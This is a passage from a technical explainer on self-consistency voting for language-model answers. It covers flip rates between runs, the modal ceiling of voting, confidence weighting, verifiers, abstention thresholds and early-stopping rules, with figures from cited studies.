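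The most-confident-path rule is more vulnerable to flips than a vote or a weighted sum, since its answer can depend on a single path. Neither Wang and Zhou nor Yuan and colleagues compared these flip rates, so the size of the difference is unknown.

### Repeating a whole vote

*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* reports flip rates for voting, which measure how often the winning answer changes between two runs. It uses public data in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini answered each question 50 times per run. The winning answer differed on 40% of 178 GPQA Diamond questions and 82% of 175 AIME questions.

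Random draws can't explain how often the winner changed between runs. On GPQA, it changed on 17% of the questions where at least 98% of the answers in one run had agreed. If the model's probability of giving that answer were anywhere near 98%, a second vote of 50 would almost never have a different winner. On AIME, the winner changed on 78% of the questions where at least 84% of the answers had agreed.

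This is probably because something else changed between the runs. They came from different batches of the original data collection, and the paper warns that its AIME figure mixes differences between batches with random variation. These flip rates therefore reflect changes in the setup more than the effect of repeating a vote under fixed conditions.

Two other studies kept the conditions more constant. *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) repeated a five-path vote five times on 181 difficult questions. The standard deviation of accuracy was at most 3.2 points, although two runs differed by 8 points.

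*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often language models that judge other models' answers gave the same verdict in a small vote as in a vote of 50. On the 15 questions with flip rates of at least 10%, it took 15 votes to match that verdict 90% of the time. On the hardest questions, even 50 votes were not enough to reach 95%.

### How a steady score hides changing answers

A test score stays the same if as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. In *CrossProjection* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning about buildings, a model called Terra answered the same 96 questions twice. It scored 46 both times, but ten answers had changed in each direction.

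The pattern also appears in larger tests. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 wrote formal specifications for software, which were then audited. Its overall results hardly changed over four repetitions, and it passed an average of 49.6% of the 500 audits. It passed 24% every time and failed 28% every time, while the outcome of the other 49% varied. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), GPT-5.1 used scientific simulation software to answer 200 questions. Its score had a standard deviation of 4.1 points over four runs, but 59% of its answers changed between right and wrong.

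A short calculation links the two kinds of variation. Suppose a procedure answers question i correctly with probability p_i, independently of the other questions. The variance of the number of correct answers is the sum of p_i(1 − p_i). Two runs differ in correctness on question i with probability 2p_i(1 − p_i), so

expected changes between right and wrong = 2 × (standard deviation of the score, in questions)²

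On MATH500, a standard deviation of 1.04 points equals 5.2 questions. If the questions varied independently, about 54 of the 500 answers would change between right and wrong from one setup to another. This estimate doesn't count changes from one wrong answer to another, so the total number of changed answers could be higher.

The earliest evidence that voting is stable comes from such scores. In 2022, Wang and colleagues reported that over ten runs with forty paths per question, the standard deviation of the vote's accuracy was at most 0.5 points on every test. On a test with 1,320 questions, like GSM8K, about 87 answers could still change between right and wrong within that limit.

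Some of the reported variation may also not have come from drawing new paths. In one table, the standard deviation of accuracy is up to 0.5 points for the vote but 0.0 for every weighted sum. New paths would almost certainly have changed the accuracy of the weighted sums too. A vote over beams also varied, by up to 0.7 points, although beam search draws nothing at random. Both patterns would make sense if those runs reused the same paths and differed only in how the program broke ties.

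### Changing the settings or the prompt

The vote's accuracy on GSM8K was similar across a range of sampling settings. Those scores are also weak evidence that individual answers are stable, because the vote could get different questions right under each setting and still have similar overall accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also tested flawed prompts with LaMDA-137B, an older Google model. They replaced the numbers in the worked examples with random ones but kept the final answers, so an example might contain the equation 7 + 6 = 5. With greedy decoding, this lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 17.1% to 14.9%. A vote over forty paths with the flawed prompt scored 23.4%.

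Wang and colleagues present this as evidence that voting makes a model more robust to imperfect prompts. Voting more than made up for the loss from the flawed examples, but it was no less sensitive to them than greedy decoding. Its score dropped 4.3 points from the 27.7% it reached with the correct prompt, while greedy decoding dropped only 2.2 points. The vote's relative drop was also slightly larger.

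More recent studies change the wording of the question. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) gave models six versions of each multiple-choice question, the original and five paraphrases. On average, models gave the same answer to all six versions on 70% to 85% of the questions. The other 15% to 30% includes questions where only one version got a different answer, so two versions picked at random would disagree less often than that.

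*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) paraphrased questions from GSM8K, MATH-500 and other tests. Both the average accuracy over the paraphrases and the accuracy of a vote over them mostly stayed within 5 points of the accuracy on the original wording, and the largest difference was 7.3 points. Individual answers changed much more than accuracy did. On the two mathematics tests, stronger models and those with reasoning turned on switched less between right and wrong answers, but the values they gave still varied.

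### Reading the agreement share

The agreement share is the fraction of paths that reach the winning answer. It provides information about both whether another vote would have the same winner and whether that winner is correct.

Repeatability is the simpler of the two. Suppose there are two possible answers, the settings stay fixed, and every split of the model's preferences was equally likely beforehand. After a vote of 40 sampled paths, the approximate chance that another vote of 40 has the same winner is:

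| Result | Agreement share | Same winner next time |
|---|---|---|
| 21–19 | 52.5% | 59% |
| 24–16 | 60% | 81% |
| 27–13 | 67.5% | 95% |
| 30–10 | 75% | 99% |

When paths are branched, the share that reach an answer doesn't estimate how often the model would reach it by sampling, because branching forces each path to begin with a different token. In the ducks problem, 18 has 40% of the paths and 72% of the total margin, but neither figure is the probability of getting 18 by sampling.

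Whether the winning answer is correct is harder to judge. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, show that disagreement becomes more common as voters are added, even when the majority is reliable, so people who take any disagreement as a bad sign may be misled. They consider independent voters choosing between two answers, and count a vote as visibly split if each side has at least two votes.

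If each voter is right 90% of the time, five voters split, with at least two in the minority, only 8% of the time. With 20 voters, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet the vote is split 61% of the time. With 100 voters, a split is almost certain. As the number of voters grows, the minority's share settles at around 10%. If each voter is right less than 80% of the time, a split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority. This happens at six voters when each is right 60% of the time and at 14 when each is right 70% of the time.

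The size of the winner's lead is more informative than the mere presence of dissent. If each path is right with probability p and the winner leads by d votes, the odds that it is correct are

(p / (1 − p))^d

If each reasoning path has a 70% chance of being right, a majority vote of 14 paths is right 93.8% of the time on average. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that this falls to 84.5% when the vote splits 8–6. By the same formula, a 26–24 split is equally strong evidence, because the lead is also two votes.

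The formula requires knowing p for each question, and the votes don't fully determine it. If a model is right on 30% of its paths, its votes split exactly as often as when it is right on 70%, but the wrong answer is usually ahead, and a large lead then shows that the model strongly prefers a wrong answer.

Agreement is a useful but imperfect guide to correctness. Wang and colleagues found that agreement rose with accuracy on GSM8K. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, the agreement share separated correct from incorrect votes with an AUROC of 0.770 over all questions. The chance that two of the answers match, which is one minus the flip rate of a single path, did no better, at 0.769. Among the 20% of runs with the most agreement, the winning answer was right 42% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, test and prompt.

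Agreement between runs can also help a system decide whether to answer. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) simulated this by repeatedly drawing three runs per task at random from existing agent runs. A majority vote of the three raised accuracy by at most two points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised it by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but left 38% to 46% of the tasks unanswered. On 5.5% to 10% of tasks, the agents consistently gave a wrong answer, which this filter can't catch.

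### A test to run

The following test measures all three kinds of stability and compares the rules on the same paths. It requires an open model or a service that returns token probabilities.

1. Choose a few hundred questions on which the model's paths sometimes disagree. Fix the model version, prompt, sampling settings, method of extracting answers and tie-break before starting.

2. Sample 400 paths per question and divide them at random into ten groups of 40. Treat each group as one run. The groups must not overlap, because shared paths would make the runs look too similar.

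3. Apply the most-confident-path rule, the majority vote and the weighted sum to every group. For each rule and question, ten runs form 45 pairs. The fraction of pairs with different answers estimates the flip rate. Average it over the questions, and report it next to accuracy, with a separate count of the changes between right and wrong.

4. To measure the effect of rounding, generate ten branched paths per question with greedy continuation, and repeat this in BF16 with batch sizes of 1, 8 and 32. Apply the same three rules and count the changed answers. Then repeat the test with software that gives the same result for every batch size. Any changes that remain point to a fault in the test.

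5. Change one setting at a time, such as the temperature, the number of paths or the wording of the question, and draw new groups. Calculate how often a run with the old setting disagrees with a run with the new one, then subtract the average of the two flip rates within each setting. If r_a and s_a are the probabilities of returning answer a under the two settings, the result estimates half the sum of (r_a − s_a)². It is zero if the change made no difference, however much the answers vary from run to run.

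6. Estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing a new set of questions from the original ones, with replacement, and recalculating the difference between two rules each time. Resample whole questions, because the 45 pairs for one question are not independent.

If computing time is short, cutting the number of runs is usually better than cutting the number of questions. For estimating self-consistency error, though, Nowak recommends a roughly even balance between questions and responses per question, which for 10,000 responses means about 63 questions with 160 responses each. This measure needs many repeats because small samples underestimate it. If a model gives two answers equally often, the true error is 0.5, but the estimate from two responses is 0.25 on average. The fraction of disagreeing pairs gives an unbiased estimate of the average flip rate even with two runs per question.

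## Wrong answers that win the vote, and how many paths to draw

Voting makes results worse on questions where a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer. As the number of paths grows, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often, whether or not it is correct.

In the earlier example, a model reaches the correct answer on 30% of its paths and the same wrong answer on 40%. The table shows approximate results for votes of different sizes, assuming that the remaining answers never agree with each other and that ties are broken at random.

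| Paths | At least one path is correct | The vote is correct | Flip rate of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 0.75 |
| 11 | 98% | 35% | 0.45 |
| 41 | over 99.9% | 22% | 0.34 |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 11% | 0.20 |
| 401 | over 99.9% | 1% | 0.02 |

A small vote does slightly better than a single path because it removes the scattered answers. With more paths, chance matters less, and the shared wrong answer wins more often because it is more common than the correct one. At 401 paths the vote is almost always wrong but returns the same answer nearly every time, so anyone who judged the system by repeating the vote would think it was becoming more reliable.

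### Where the vote levels off

As more paths are drawn, the vote on each question settles on the modal answer, the one the model gives most often. The vote's accuracy over a whole test therefore approaches the fraction of questions whose modal answer is correct. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call this limit the modal ceiling. Coverage, the fraction of questions with at least one correct path, can keep rising, because any answer the model gives with some probability eventually appears.

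They measured the gap between the two on large sets of answers that other researchers had released.

| Test | Model | Paths per question | One path | Vote levels off at | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 10,000 | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% |

On MATH-500, the vote's accuracy leveled off by about 64 of the 256 paths. For 43% of the questions, at least one path reached the correct answer, but a wrong answer won the vote. Voting was still much more accurate than a single path. More than half of the paths reached the correct answer for only 20% of the questions, so most of the vote's correct answers won without a majority.

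Coverage overstates what a model can solve, because it also counts lucky guesses. On a test with four options, 64 random guesses would almost always include the right letter.

Voting can also raise average accuracy while making a correct answer less likely on many questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 paths for each GPQA Diamond question from two small models without a reasoning mode. For Qwen2.5-7B, voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions. For Llama-3-8B, the average rose from 27.3% to 31.3%, while 65.7% of the questions got worse. The averages rose because large gains on a minority of questions outweighed the losses on the rest. Both models score close to the 25% expected from guessing, so these proportions are weak evidence about stronger models.

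More varied paths might raise the highest accuracy that voting can reach, but only if the variety lowers the probability of the shared wrong answer more than that of the correct one. Bay and Yearick did not test this, but they published a plan for an experiment with at least 200 problems and at least 256 attempts per problem under each sampling setting.

Some evidence suggests that mixing different models helps. In *Best-of-∞*, Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025) estimated that a vote with unlimited paths would score 90.0% on AIME 2025 for GPT-OSS-20B, 73.0% for Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, and 93.3% for a mixture of the two. The mixture's gain over GPT-OSS-20B is one question in 30, and the mixture was tuned on the same test. When they instead tuned three-model mixtures on AIME 2024, 106 of 165 matched or beat their best member on AIME 2025.

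### A separate limit on measuring accuracy

Bay and Yearick describe another limit, which concerns how precisely a test measures a model's average accuracy. Attempts at the same question tend to succeed or fail together because some questions are easy and others hard. Let ρ be the correlation between the correctness of two attempts at the same question. For estimating average accuracy, n attempts at a question are worth only

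n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

attempts at different questions. For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, ρ was 0.47. Ten attempts at a question were therefore worth about 1.9 attempts at different questions, and 10,000 were worth about 2.1. A tester who wants a more precise score should add questions instead of attempts.

The vote levels off because it already returns the modal answer, not because of this correlation. For a fixed question, Bay and Yearick found almost no correlation between attempts (about 0.0007), so the paths behaved like independent draws.

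### When a confident minority can win

A weighted sum can return a correct answer that would lose a plain vote. In the example where 30% of paths are correct and 40% share the same error, the correct paths would need an average score more than a third higher than the wrong ones to win. In the problem about the 16 glasses, the difference in scores was easily large enough because the wrong paths had tiny answer margins.

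If the paths with the shared error instead had an average margin of 0.9, the correct paths would need an average above 1.2 to win, which is impossible because a margin can't exceed 1. Confidence therefore helps most when the wrong answer is a guess, and much less when the wrong answer follows from an early mistake, as in the baker's problem.

Bahuguna found that models could be extremely confident in minority answers too. When a path from Qwen2.5-7B ended in an answer other than the winning one, the model typically gave that answer at least 700 million times the probability of the next-best option. Across the whole test, correct paths had high margins between the top two options slightly more often than wrong ones, but there was no reliable difference among paths for the same question.

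Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes by confidence with eight models and five tests. After correction for the number of comparisons, none of the 280 combinations did significantly better than a plain vote. The weighted and plain votes gave the same answer in 98.5% of cases, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. The meaning of a confidence score could also change with the reasoning mode. In a formula combining six signals for Qwen3-8B, high confidence in the answer tokens counted for an answer with the mode off and against it with the mode on.

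These experiments used only eight paths per question and didn't test confidence filtering, which, with hundreds of paths, gave larger gains on some competition problems. They still suggest that a plain vote is the safer default when nobody has tested the score on the model being used.

### When an outside check is worth more than another path

A checker that recognised every correct answer would make accuracy equal to coverage, the share of problems that at least one path solves. On MATH-500, this would raise the small Llama model's score from 45% to 88% with the same 256 paths. Once a wrong answer has won the vote, such a checker would help far more than another path.

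An imperfect checker can also help if its mistakes differ from the model's. In the example with shares of 30% and 40%, suppose the checker accepts every correct path and 5% of the wrong ones, whatever their answer. About 90% of the accepted paths are then correct. If the checker instead accepts every path with the shared error, that error still wins because it has more accepted paths than the correct answer.

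For arithmetic, the check can be a calculator or a short program. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites results on GSM-HARD, a set of word problems with larger numbers. OpenAI's Codex model scored 23.1% when it worked out answers in text and 61.2% when it wrote programs for a computer to run. Running a program removes calculation errors, but a program based on a misreading of the problem still gives the wrong answer.

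For code, where voting seldom works, the usual check is a test suite, which can miss errors in cases it doesn't cover.

Trained verifiers are less dependable. In experiments by Kuang and colleagues, the top-scored path beat a vote with some graders but not with others. Komiyama and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B write five answers to each AIME 2025 question and compared ways of choosing among them. The majority vote did better than both reward models, which are trained to score answers, and a language model acting as judge. A trained verifier is worth using only if it beats the vote on questions with known answers.

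A good verifier can also reduce the number of paths a system needs. If the gap between the probabilities of the two leading answers is halved, a vote needs about four times as many paths to separate them. According to work cited in *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026), the number grows only linearly when a verifier chooses the answer, so it would about double.

### Declining to answer when agreement is weak

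A system can also return no answer and pass the question to a person or a stronger model. The simplest rule is to answer only if the winner's agreement share is above a threshold. In the running example, a threshold of 50% would usually stop a large vote from returning the shared error, because that error appears on only about 40% of the paths. The system would still return an error that appeared on 90% of the paths.

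Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *Pause and Reflect*, show how to set the threshold. Their system draws 16 paths, scores each one and converts the scores into voting weights. The winner's share of the total weight serves as the confidence in the answer. They then use 200 questions with known answers to find the lowest threshold at which the system rarely gives a wrong answer. If α is the highest acceptable rate of wrong answers and n is the number of these questions, the fraction answered wrongly must be at most

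α − (1 − α)/n

For a target of 10% and 200 questions, this allows 19 wrong answers instead of 20. The correction is part of conformal risk control, which guarantees that, on average over possible sets of calibration questions, the chance of giving a wrong answer to a new question is at most α. The guarantee holds whichever score the system uses, but it requires that the new questions resemble the calibration questions, and it doesn't apply to each question separately.

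The table shows results when a reward model provides the scores. The last two columns give accuracy on the questions the system answered, with the share it answered in brackets.

| Model and test | Majority vote, all questions | Target of 10% | Target of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, hardest MATH questions | 53.6% | 83.2% (55%) | 90.2% (45%) |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 71.3% | 87.2% (75%) | 92.3% (63%) |
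| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, GSM8K | 82.3% | 90.1% (95%) | 94.9% (80%) |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH | 88.0% | 89.0% (96%) | 93.5% (77%) |
| Qwen3-14B, GSM8K | 89.2% | 90.7% (96%) | 94.6% (86%) |

The target limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including the unanswered ones. In the first row, the system gave wrong answers to about 9% of all questions, which met the 10% target. But it answered only 55% of the questions, so about 17% of its answers were wrong.

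Most of the gain in accuracy came from declining questions. When the system had to answer every question, weighting the votes clearly raised accuracy in only one of the five rows, from 82.3% to 87.4% on GSM8K with the DeepSeek model. For Qwen3-14B, weighting slightly lowered accuracy on both tests. But in the first three rows, weighting let the system answer more questions at the same target.

Declining questions improves accuracy only if correct winners pass the threshold more often than wrong ones. Let p be the vote's accuracy on all questions, s the fraction of correct winners that pass and e the fraction of wrong winners that pass. Then

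accuracy on answered questions = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × e)

If a system would get 80% of questions right by answering all of them, and it gives 90% of its correct answers but only 30% of its wrong ones, it answers 78% of the questions and its accuracy rises to 92%. If it gives 90% of both, accuracy stays at 80% and leaving questions unanswered brings no benefit.

Bahuguna found that Llama-3-8B's winning answers were right only 28.6% of the time on the GPQA Diamond questions with the highest agreement, less often than on those with low agreement. An agreement threshold would do harm in this case, so any threshold needs to be tested on the model and kind of question it will be used for.

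### When to stop drawing paths

Generating 20 paths of similar length takes about 20 times as many tokens as generating one. Many of these tokens are wasted on easy questions, where the first few paths already agree. Several methods therefore determine during the vote whether to draw more paths.

The most cautious rule stops drawing paths when the remaining ones can't change the winner. It always gives the same result as the full vote, but it saves less than half of the paths. A planned vote of 40 needs at least 21, because 20 identical answers could still be tied. *EMS* (2026) applies this idea to votes among several AI agents.

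Adaptive-Consistency, a method from 2023, stops drawing paths when the most common answer will probably stay ahead. It estimates the probability that this answer really is more likely than the second most common one. If every split between the two was equally likely beforehand, a score of 3–0 gives a probability of 94%, 4–0 gives 97%, and 6–1 gives 96%. With a threshold of 95%, the system could therefore stop after four identical answers. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, cites reductions of up to 7.9 times in the number of paths, with a loss of accuracy below 0.1%.

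Early-stopping self-consistency draws paths in small batches and stops when all the answers in a batch agree. If each path has an 80% chance of reaching the most common answer, a batch of five agrees on it about a third of the time. If the chance is 40%, this happens only 1% of the time, so the system usually keeps drawing.

Komiyama and colleagues use a calculation similar to Adaptive-Consistency's, but allow for answers that haven't appeared yet. With GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, an average of three paths per question matched the accuracy of a fixed vote of ten paths, and an average of about ten matched a fixed vote of 100. The saving in tokens was smaller than the saving in paths, because the method stops earliest on easy questions, where each path tends to be short.

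Voting still needs many paths when the leading answers are nearly tied. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BARS*, simulated answers with known probabilities. When the top two were at most five percentage points apart, a vote of 200 still missed the most probable answer 21% to 33% of the time. Their method can stop early, take a vote, or decline to answer if the number of paths allowed looks too small. On GSM8K, a practical version without a formal guarantee used 22.3% fewer paths than a fixed vote of eight, but declined 18.8% of the questions. The version with a guarantee would need about 1,600 paths before it could stop early on a 40-point lead, and about 20,000 for a 20-point lead.

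All these rules test whether the leading answer is the one the model would give most often. If that answer is wrong, they stop sampling just as early as they would for a correct answer with the same lead.

Stopping rules can also make users wait longer. A full vote can generate all its paths at once, while a system that works in batches has to finish one batch before deciding on the next. Sultan and Astudillo (2025), in *Confidence-Weighted Token Set Cover for Early Hypothesis Pruning in Self-Consistency*, avoid this by starting all the paths together and dropping some along the way. To drop paths that add little new, their method periodically selects a set of partial paths to keep that together contain every distinct token written so far, favoring confident paths.

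The method often used 10% to 35% fewer tokens on MATH-500 and AIME, and it did better than random pruning in 37 of 40 test setups. The reported savings may be optimistic, because Sultan and Astudillo used the test results to find the interval at which accuracy matched the full vote's. A user would have to choose the interval in advance. DeepConf also drops paths early, but by confidence alone.

### What voting still adds for strong models

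For a strong model on an easy test, most of the benefit comes from the first few paths. Loo tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, on MATH-500. Accuracy was 98.0% with one path, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with fifteen. Per thousand questions, going from one path to three adds 12 correct answers for 2,000 extra paths, or about 170 paths per added correct answer. Going from three to fifteen adds four more for another 12,000 paths, or 3,000 per added correct answer.

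When Loo increased the number of paths from 1 to 20, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained only 0.4 points on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents. That is one question out of 250. On MATH-500, the model's accuracy peaked at around 10 paths and fell slightly after 15.

Loo attributes the decline to extra paths adding noise to problems the model already solves. Extra paths shouldn't hurt a plain vote on those problems, because they make it more likely to return the model's most common answer, which is already correct. Loo's system instead had another model read the paths and pick the most consistent answer, so the longer input may have caused some of the errors. The decline was also small enough to be due to chance.

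Harder tests leave more room for improvement. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, gained 14 points on the 2025 HMMT. A strong model can therefore still benefit from voting, as long as its paths disagree and the correct answer is the most common one.

A reasonable approach is to draw three to five paths, stop if they agree, and draw more only if the extra accuracy is worth the compute. A few dozen paths often give most of the benefit. If the vote between two answers is still close by then, an outside check is usually a better use of resources than hundreds more paths.

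### Matching the remedy to the problem

Cai and colleagues match common failures with likely causes and remedies. They present the matches as hypotheses because the same symptom can have several causes. The table below does the same for voting, and its suggestions are also hypotheses.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Answers vary, but one has a clear lead | Random variation between paths | A small vote with a stopping rule |
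| Two answers stay nearly tied | The model gives them similar probabilities | An outside check, or no answer |
| Many paths make the same slip in a calculation | A shared arithmetic error | A calculator or a program |
| Many paths misread the question in the same way | A shared error of interpretation | A clearer question or a different model |
| The correct answer appears but seldom wins | A wrong modal answer | A test suite or a verifier that beats the vote on known answers |
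| High agreement doesn't go with high accuracy | Errors that the paths share | An outside check instead of an agreement threshold |
| Nearly all paths agree and accuracy is high | Little left for voting to correct | One path, or three if errors are costly |
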